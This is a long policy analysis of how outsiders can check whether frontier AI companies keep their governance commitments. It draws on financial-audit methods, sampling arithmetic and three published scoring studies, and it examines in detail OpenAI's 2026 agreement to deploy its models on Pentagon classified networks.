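# Whether frontier AI companies' governance commitments keep pace with deployment, and how this can be checked

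## What a governance commitment is and what shows it is kept

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Laws written specifically for them are few and recent, so much of what restrains them is their own promises, such as to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to refuse certain military uses, or to give a board committee the power to stop a launch. A governance commitment is a public or contractual statement that a company will do, or refrain from doing, something specific. "We will review every flagged conversation within 24 hours" is a commitment in this sense, but "We take safety seriously" is not because it names no particular action.

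Outsiders have trouble telling whether companies keep their governance commitments. A common commitment is the safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one by May 2025 and that it often remains unclear whether they follow them. The people who run a framework know whether it is followed, but customers, governments and rival companies mostly don't, and the company's own directors and senior managers may not either.

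On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines, or uses the company says it will not permit. One is mass domestic surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI added contract language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance through commercially bought personal data.

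The red lines are the commitment, and the controls are meant to carry it out. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, runs its own classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses) around them, and assigns engineers and researchers with security clearances. Evidence would show that these controls work. OpenAI wrote that its set-up "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but this is the company's own prediction. Monday's amendment tightened the commitment, but the published update mentions no new classifiers or staff and contains no evidence that the controls work.

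### Kinds of commitment and who can enforce them

Commitments differ most in who can do something about a breach.

| Kind | What it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A statement in a blog post, interview or joint declaration | Nobody directly, though a consumer regulator may act if the statement deceived customers |
| Safety framework | A published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The company's management and board; in California also the state attorney general, under SB 53 |
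| Usage policy | The company's rules on what customers may do with its models | The company, against its customers |
| Contract term | A promise between the company and one customer | Either party, usually by ending the contract or suing |
| Corporate duty | A duty in the company's charter, or in a binding agreement with a state official | Directors, some shareholders, and in some cases a state attorney general |
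| Statute | A law that requires or forbids something | The regulator or prosecutor whom the law names, through the courts |

A usage policy binds the customer. The rule "customers may not use our models for surveillance" does not by itself commit the company to catching and stopping surveillance, though a reader may take it that way. That would be a separate commitment, which the company may never have made. If the company decides to overlook a breach by a large customer, outsiders usually have no way to make it act.

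Contract terms have more force, but only for the parties. The public normally cannot sue to enforce a contract between an AI company and a ministry, and often cannot read it. OpenAI wrote in an FAQ that it could terminate its agreement with the government if the government broke the terms. That is a real remedy, but it depends on the company noticing the breach and choosing to give up the customer.

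The same promise can exist in several forms with different wording. OpenAI's public red line rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract passage it published rules out *independently* directing them, and only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The contract version is narrower, and it is the one a court would read. A promise can also become more binding. Safety frameworks start out as voluntary documents, but SB 53, the California law on large frontier developers, attaches penalties to breaking them.

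### Design and operation

Accountants have worked on how to check promises like these for much longer than anyone in AI. Companies listed in the United States must keep controls over their financial reporting, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing those controls. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor tests the design and operation of each control. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it is in fact run that way, by someone with that competence and authority.

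A rule that one employee must read 5,000 flagged conversations a day fails on design, because nobody could do it properly. A well-staffed review team that the company quietly moves to other work in March passes on design but fails on operation from then on. In its manual for federal audits, GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, also has a separate step between these two for checking whether anyone has started using the control at all. A published safety framework shows a reader outside the company only that the control exists on paper.

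Two further auditing rules carry over well to AI companies. First, auditors may not infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) repeats this rule because inspectors kept finding weak tests of controls. Similarly, a company's statement that it knows of no misuse is poor evidence that its misuse control works, since a broken detector would also find none. The severity of a weakness likewise depends on what could get through, not on whether anything has. Second, PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail. One late review does not make a review system worthless, although it does break a promise to complete every review on time.

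Methods borrowed from financial auditing have limits here. Financial controls guard against wrong numbers, and auditors broadly agree on what a wrong number is, but there is no comparable agreement on when a company has adequately reduced the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. A company with a weak framework could pass the first kind of review and fail the second. Compliance reviews also require interpretation, because someone has to turn the framework into a list of controls before anyone can test them. If the framework is vague, the reviewer who writes that list partly decides what the company promised.

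### Four sources of evidence

The PCAOB ranks the tests an auditor can run on a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, observing the control, inspecting records, and repeating the control independently.

PCAOB and GAO agree that asking staff can never be enough by itself. GAO gives more weight to answers that are specific rather than general, written rather than oral, and given by several people rather than one. Asking misses whatever staff do not know or will not tell. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as one of the practical obstacles to reviews, though they also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management. A company's published list of questions and answers is also this kind of evidence, and among the weakest, because the company chose the questions.

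Observation is much better evidence for the moment it covers. GAO rates it highly reliable while the auditor is present and worth nothing for any other time, so an evaluator who spends an afternoon with a review team learns only how the team worked that afternoon. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the general standard on audit evidence, also mentions as a limit that people may do the job differently when they know someone is watching.

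Records cover periods when no one was observing a control, and an auditor can examine them at any time, but their quality as evidence varies widely. Flowcharts, procedures and manuals are evidence only of a control's design, and GAO expects auditors to have further evidence before they treat the control as operating. According to PCAOB, a signature on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review was effective, since a person can sign without reading. If the company compiled the records, the auditor has to test whether they are accurate and complete. Some controls leave no record, such as management's philosophy and operating style, which is PCAOB's example. In an AI company, another might be the chief executive's willingness to hear bad news from a safety team.

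An auditor repeats a control by carrying it out again and comparing the results. At an AI company, the auditor could judge conversations that staff have already judged, without seeing the first verdicts, and count the disagreements. The auditor could also send the same test prompts through the same classifier. Repeating a control is the strongest of the four tests, but it misses cases that never reached the control. An auditor who applies a bad rule correctly will reproduce the bad answer. If engineers have updated the classifier since spring, a test in autumn measures the autumn version. The auditor also needs the original material, which a company may refuse to give and, on a classified network, may have no right to give.

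### A promise, a sample and some arithmetic

Suppose a company promises that a person will review every flagged conversation within 24 hours. Its log for one quarter lists 12,000 flagged conversations. An auditor draws 60 at random and compares the time of each flag with the time of the review. Of the 60, 57 were reviewed within 24 hours, one after 31 hours and one after 52 hours. The auditor finds no record of a review for the last one.

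Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors ordinarily count an item they cannot check as a failure. That makes three failures in 60, or 5 percent.

PCAOB happens to use the same sample size in its own illustration. An auditor who is willing to tolerate failures in 5 percent of cases, and who finds none in 60, may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to be higher. With two or more failures the auditor may conclude that the risk is too great. The arithmetic behind this is short. If the true failure rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of drawing 60 clean cases would be

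0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or about 1 in 22, so a clean sample counts for something. The chance of drawing two failures or fewer would be about 42 percent, so a sample with two failures does very little to rule out a rate of 5 percent or more. With three failures, a 90 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.4 to 12.4 percent. Over the quarter that is anything from roughly 165 to 1,490 conversations, with 600 as the best single estimate.

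No statistics are needed to show that the company broke its promise as worded, because it said "every" and two reviews were late. A clean sample could not have shown that it kept the promise, since 60 clean draws are compatible with a failure rate just under 5 percent, or nearly 600 late reviews. The statistics are useful for estimating how often the control fails.

Sampling is also an odd way to check the timing in this example. A short script could compare all 12,000 pairs of timestamps, and the PCAOB lists automation as a reason to test every item. Sampling is useful for checking the quality of the reviews, because somebody has to reread each conversation. So far the auditor has looked only at timestamps, which would have produced the same 57 passes if a reviewer had opened each conversation for four seconds.

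The largest gap is that the auditor sampled only from the log of flagged conversations, which omits every conversation the classifier failed to flag. As the PCAOB points out about accounts, sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. If the auditor wrote 100 test conversations that plainly broke the usage policy and the classifier flagged 70, the other 30 would never enter the queue. The company could keep its 24-hour promise perfectly without anyone reading them. No sample from the log, of any size, would expose this design fault.

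If the company had picked the 60, the auditor could not project the result to the other 11,940. The PCAOB tells auditors to look into the cause of failures. Three failures scattered over a quarter may be ordinary carelessness, but three on the weekend after a product launch would suggest that the company deployed faster than it hired reviewers.

### Five questions for each case

The 2025 and 2026 cases in the following sections rarely include evidence as systematic as a random sample, but we can still ask five questions about each.

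1. **What exactly was promised, and when?** The wording decides what counts as a breach, and the date decides which wording applied. If a company rewrites a promise after an incident, the earlier text is the one to hold it to for that incident.
2. **Did the control exist before deployment?** A control that arrives afterwards may be a good one, but it did nothing for the people exposed in the meantime.
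3. **Who can see whether it operates?** The answer may be the company alone, the customer, a regulator, or an outside evaluator with access to internal systems and staff.
4. **Has it ever changed a decision?** A committee with the power to stop a launch is easier to believe in once it has stopped or delayed one. A blank record is ambiguous, because the committee may have had no reason to act.
5. **What changed after a failure?** A new policy is a change of design. It takes time in use before anyone can test its operation, and PCAOB requires that a replacement control has run for a sufficient period before an auditor relies on it.

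The fourth question is the hardest to answer from outside, since companies seldom announce that a committee delayed a launch. It is probably also the most informative. According to GAO, a control's effectiveness depends on what people do when it finds a problem, and its paperwork can be flawless even if nobody acts on what it finds.

### Deploying before every rule is settled

Requiring a company to finish all its rules before it deploys anything would be too strict. Auditors can test whether rules are followed in practice only once they are in operation, and a longer test period gives stronger evidence. Some rules also have to wait for experience, because customers find uses that nobody at the company had thought of. Companies can also argue that if a careful company stays out, the customer may buy from one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI made a version of this argument about the Pentagon,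 writing that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work and that its own layered approach protected better. It also said that it had earlier held back from classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready, and that it wanted to calm a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies.

These reasons are respectable, but they support a limited early deployment much better than an open-ended one. A company takes less risk if it runs the model in its own cloud, logs everything from the first day and can cut off access than if it hands over a copy of the model and promises rules later. A company can also announce a deal before it deploys anything. When OpenAI announced its deal, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026), so there was probably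 some time to repair the terms before anyone used the models under them.

OpenAI's haste over its US defense contract made it harder to tell what the company had promised. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites Axios's sources as saying on the following Tuesday that the parties had not yet formally signed the revised agreement, although the new language was already public. Anyone checking the commitment that week had to choose between the Saturday text, the Monday text and whatever the parties had signed.

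When the deployment itself comes first, the consequences are worse and harder to reverse. The customer gets used to the looser terms, and the company has to negotiate for restrictions it could have made a condition of access. Deploying first can also leave gaps in the evidence. An auditor who arrives in June can test a control that began in May, but if nobody kept logs in March and April, there may be no way to find out what the model did in those months.

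## Scoring commitments from published documents

People outside a company can read what it publishes, though they cannot sample cases from its review log. Three groups have systematically read these documents and produced scores from them. Most of what they score comes from two sets of promises that companies made to governments, one to the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

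### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the list, the companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), covering weapons, hacking and societal harms among other risks
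2. share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could run
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
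7. do research on societal risks, including bias and privacy
8. put AI to work on society's greatest challenges

The commitments applied to fewer models than the list suggests. The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company that never trained a stronger one had arguably promised very little. The commitments carried no penalties, the White House did not set up any monitoring, and only the sixth commitment required signatories to publish anything.

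Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, assessed the White House commitments in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a year after President Biden called them "real" and "concrete". He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for finding flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was worded so loosely that, in his view, these programmes still arguably complied.

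Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They included most of the large American developers that had signed the White House commitments, and several companies that had not, including Mistral, Samsung, G42 and xAI. There are also eight Seoul commitments, which are meant to improve risk management, increase accountability and provide enough transparency for outsiders. Their main result is the safety framework, which each signatory promised to publish. Most of today's frameworks come from that promise. Six signatories, including Mistral and Inflection, had still not published one by late 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit SaferAI.

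### Thirty indicators and 480 verdicts

To test whether 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase copied from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company got a 1 if they found a public document from it that adequately showed it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if the documents had too little detail or they found none. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks.

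Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Scoring by coin toss would have produced agreement on about half, so the first readings involved a good deal of judgment. The team attributes this mainly to vague commitments and to differences in the companies' documentation.

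One indicator covers whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. The commitment does not define empowerment, so the scorers defined it themselves. They required documents that identify such a team and indicate that it has adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. A web page that introduces the team and praises its work would meet only the first condition. If the company also published a launch procedure requiring the team to assess each model before release, it would earn the point. Google and Inflection earned it for safety assessments before launch and teams permitted to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. OpenAI did not earn it, although it ranked first overall.

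Wang and colleagues scored some claims strictly. Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and gave no credit for information sharing, which they read as requiring more than public disclosure. They were more lenient when a company's actions conflicted, crediting constructive steps even if the company was also doing something that worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

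OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple scored lowest at 13. The average is 52 percent on the conference's publication page, 53 in the preprint and 54 in the abstract of the conference PDF. The publication page's figure of 52 is preferable, and the 16 company scores printed in the paper average 52.5.

Security of model weights scored lowest, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The body of the paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, which cannot be right. The commitment has three indicators and no company met all three, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.

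Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92 percent, but many got full marks because they make no audio or image models. Four of the 30 indicators belong to this commitment, so a company that only produces text could start with 13 percentage points toward its overall score without taking any action. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, based on agreements that let the institute test their models.

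The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, part of the score measures what these companies would have done anyway. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it has a commercial reason to do.

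### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, assessed what the frameworks written after the Seoul summit commit each company to. It scored 12 of them, as they stood in late 2025, against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. SaferAI also used 65 criteria in an earlier round, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered in July 2025.

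Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices, and it describes the criteria as aspirational. Companies could still score much higher than they did. SaferAI added up the best score that any of the 12 had achieved on each criterion and got 54 percent, so a company could reach three times the median by copying provisions that its peers have already published.

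That reply is good but incomplete. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers, and a strict promise is easier to make for a company whose models are unlikely to trigger it. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit because it promised an annual audit. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Tentative wording explains much of the low scoring. SaferAI marked "we may consider" below "we will", and frameworks often use phrases like "we may consider". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is material and unjustifiable. Google DeepMind's safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary", and phrases like this are one reason it scored 20 percent, one percentage point below Meta. An auditor could not test such statements, because nothing the company did would violate them.

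Internal audit was nearly absent from the companies' commitments. Seven of the 12, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit, though it is unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only procedure. More companies promised some kind of outside review. Anthropic committed to one roughly every year but limited it to whether the company had followed its own procedures. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review, not an adequacy review. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

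Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, changed their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. SaferAI found that revisions had sometimes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published in August, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing, wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and the model's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds.

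SaferAI is careful about what it infers from such changes, because a company may have learned that its first version was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public text while its internal practice stayed the same or improved. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a log of changes and the reasons for them. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

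That revision also makes Anthropic's 34 percent out of date, since SaferAI scored version 2.2 of its policy and version 3 is now in force. The other scores may be out of date too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and it dates SaferAI's latest ratings to July 2026.

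### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 index is the fourth from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A+ to F, each only in the domains within their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

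Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The best grade there was a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

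The panel had no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can see the evidence for a grade but cannot reconstruct the grade from it. In contrast, Wang and colleagues released a justification for each of their 480 verdicts, and SaferAI did the same for its criteria. Comparing editions of the index is also risky because this one added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's fall of one step may partly reflect these changes.

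Some indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | SaferAI, frameworks in late 2025 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 |
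|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 percent measure different things. The first required a public document that satisfied a short phrase, while the second judged OpenAI's framework by the standards of an industry like nuclear power. The companies' order also varies, with Google ahead of Meta in two columns and just behind it in the third. SaferAI read only the frameworks, where Meta describes threat scenarios in more detail, and not the research and model reports that raise Google's scores elsewhere.

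### Publishing and doing

All three scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and a company can disclose a practice without carrying it out well. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI points for internal red-teaming, for external red-teaming and for covering all the risks on the White House list. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe. Both accounts can be true, because the indicators cover whether red-teaming happened and which risks it addressed, but not whether the testers had enough time.

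In a plainer case from SaferAI, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. If the framework had been perfectly worded, it would have scored well even though the company didn't follow it.

Companies can also keep commitments without disclosing it. Apple, IBM and Nvidia are among the 11 that scored zero on the security of model weights. Probably at least one of the three restricts which employees can copy an unreleased model, and there are decent reasons not to describe such defences in public. Some of the other companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so the commitment never suited them. The average of 52 percent is an estimate of how much of the list companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. The share of promises they kept could be higher or lower, since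 errors are possible in both directions.

The AI Safety Index is less exposed to this problem because its reviewers also see reporting on how companies behave. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the institute marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Reviewers can make this kind of correction only when a journalist, court or former employee has brought a breach to light.

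Sharper wording alone would not make commitments checkable. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to research the alignment of superintelligent AI, or how to make systems far more capable than people do what people intend. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. Few promises in the field have contained so definite a number, yet nobody outside OpenAI could measure it, because the company had not published how much computing power it had secured. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so the company could provide nothing until 2026 and still claim to be on schedule. It also did not define which work counted as alignment research. And because the base was fixed, if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the full pledge would amount to 2 percent of the new total.

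In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote as he resigned that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. That was useful evidence, but it came from one departing employee and contained no figures. In their scoring as of seven months later, Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research. OpenAI may well deserve it, because the indicator is yes-or-no and doesn't measure how much safety research a company does.

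Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that, outside the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and that some may have kept their word in private. They defend scoring on public documents because the promises were public and because the method treats companies equally, since each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. This is a fair defence of a transparency ranking, but a weaker one for the question in the paper's title, which is whether companies make good on their commitments.

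SaferAI argues that a framework exists to let outsiders scrutinise a company's plans before a risk materialises, so omitting a practice is a fault in the framework even if staff follow that practice every day. It accepts that its scores may underrate companies with good practice but sparse documents, and overrate companies that don't follow through on what they publish. It also concedes that it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could therefore earn credit for thresholds that are too high to catch anything. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

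Their remedies differ mainly in who would do the checking. Wang and colleagues want each commitment to specify what evidence would count as fulfilling it, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. They point to a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments alongside its actions, but note that the page does not establish that Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's. Such reports would have helped with the compute pledge if OpenAI had been willing to publish the total, but the company would still have been reporting on itself. SaferAI concludes that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies follow their frameworks. It also expects the law to help somewhat, since California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

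## OpenAI's agreement to deploy on classified military networks

It is much harder to check a promise about a classified military network than to check whether a company has published a safety framework, because the prompts, the model's answers, the logs and most of the contract are secret. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon, and a lawsuit has forced the government to release some redacted contract papers. Outsiders can use these to work out fairly well what OpenAI promised, but not whether its safeguards work.

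### From a ban to a classified deal

Until early 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees have revealed that the Pentagon still had access to the models through Microsoft, which held a licence to the technology and offered it under different policies. OpenAI removed the blanket ban in 2024, which it could do without anyone else's agreement because the ban was only a usage policy. It later signed a contract with Anduril, a weapons company.

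In mid-2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) lists logistics, intelligence and general "warfighting" among their purposes. Accounts differ on the contract's date and length. SiliconANGLE describes a one-year contract won in June. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026), which draws on the contract papers, dates it to July, and Biddle gives its length as two years. These details can't be checked in the public spending database because, as the journalist Jack Poulson explains, the Pentagon used a type of agreement that is exempt from disclosure there.

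On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's own AI platform, which three million personnel use (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that this version went live for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing.

OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated the classified agreement in three days, starting on Wednesday 25 February and signing on Friday the 27th, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic was then breaking with the Pentagon over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That Friday, Axios published *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). In the afternoon, Altman told staff that a deal was emerging but the contract was not yet signed, according to Goldman's *OpenAI is negotiating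 with the U.S. government, Sam Altman tells staff*. He announced the agreement late that evening. By then, 96 employees had signed an open letter, covered by Gizmodo, asking management to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing.

OpenAI published its red lines and part of the contract on 28 February, then added two sentences on surveillance on 2 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She complained that the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails.

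In June, OpenAI restated its three red lines in a reply to Amnesty International (2026). It published principles for national security work on 8 July and announced a programme to help government overseers on 18 August. The Intercept published OpenAI's contract papers on 8 September. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as an adviser. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave the July principles as the company's position.

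### "All lawful purposes"

The contract passage that OpenAI published on 28 February begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". An ordinary usage policy forbids certain uses even if they are legal. This clause allows any use that neither the law nor another clause forbids, so the red lines depend on other clauses to rule out legal uses that would cross them.

OpenAI relied heavily on the law to rule out mass domestic surveillance, writing that the Pentagon considers it illegal and had no plans for it. But the Pentagon considers more surveillance lawful than most people would. In 2021 the office of Senator Ron Wyden found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from Americans' phones and searched it without a warrant. The Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous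 Killings* recounts the episode because Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had just told a member of the public that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. If the negotiators shared her understanding, they misjudged how much surveillance would count as lawful.

The weapons clause also depends on other rules, since it applies only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. For example, it forbids the Pentagon to let OpenAI's model direct a drone alone only if one of those rules requires a person to approve the drone's strikes. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban such weapons, and the Department judges what is appropriate.

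The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions for which those authorities already require human approval. Both clauses make a breach of the Department's own policy a breach of contract too, so OpenAI gains grounds to object. But they are much weaker than the red line, which has no conditions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quotes Altman's Friday night announcement as requiring "human responsibility for the use of force", a different standard that a fully autonomous weapon could meet if a named officer answered for it.

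The Department writes its own policies, so it could also relax them. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes make no difference. The published text hardly supports this. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023", has a date that could fix which version applies, and it appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times. thezvi, who collected lawyers' reactions that week, found that almost all of the lawyers rejected OpenAI's claim, though he saw a case for it on the directive. An unpublished clause may do what OpenAI describes. If so, it would be short, and publishing it would be very helpful.

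The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides, and noted that lawyers call such terms weasel words. Almost all government surveillance operates under some rule. For example, an office could collect the movements of every phone in a city, delete them after five years and make analysts write down a reason for each search. Most people would call this mass surveillance, but the office could fairly say that two rules constrain it. The text also barred domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Act limits the use of troops as police, so this provision only repeats existing law.

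### What the March wording adds

OpenAI's two new sentences were a real improvement on this. The first states that, consistent with applicable laws, the Department may not "intentionally" use the system to carry out domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data.

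The main improvement is the mention of commercial data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote in a post that thezvi quoted that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence goes beyond current law, which lets agencies search them freely. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, also saw a significant improvement on surveillance. He added that the new text does not change the weapons clause, and that nobody can say anything definite without the full contract.

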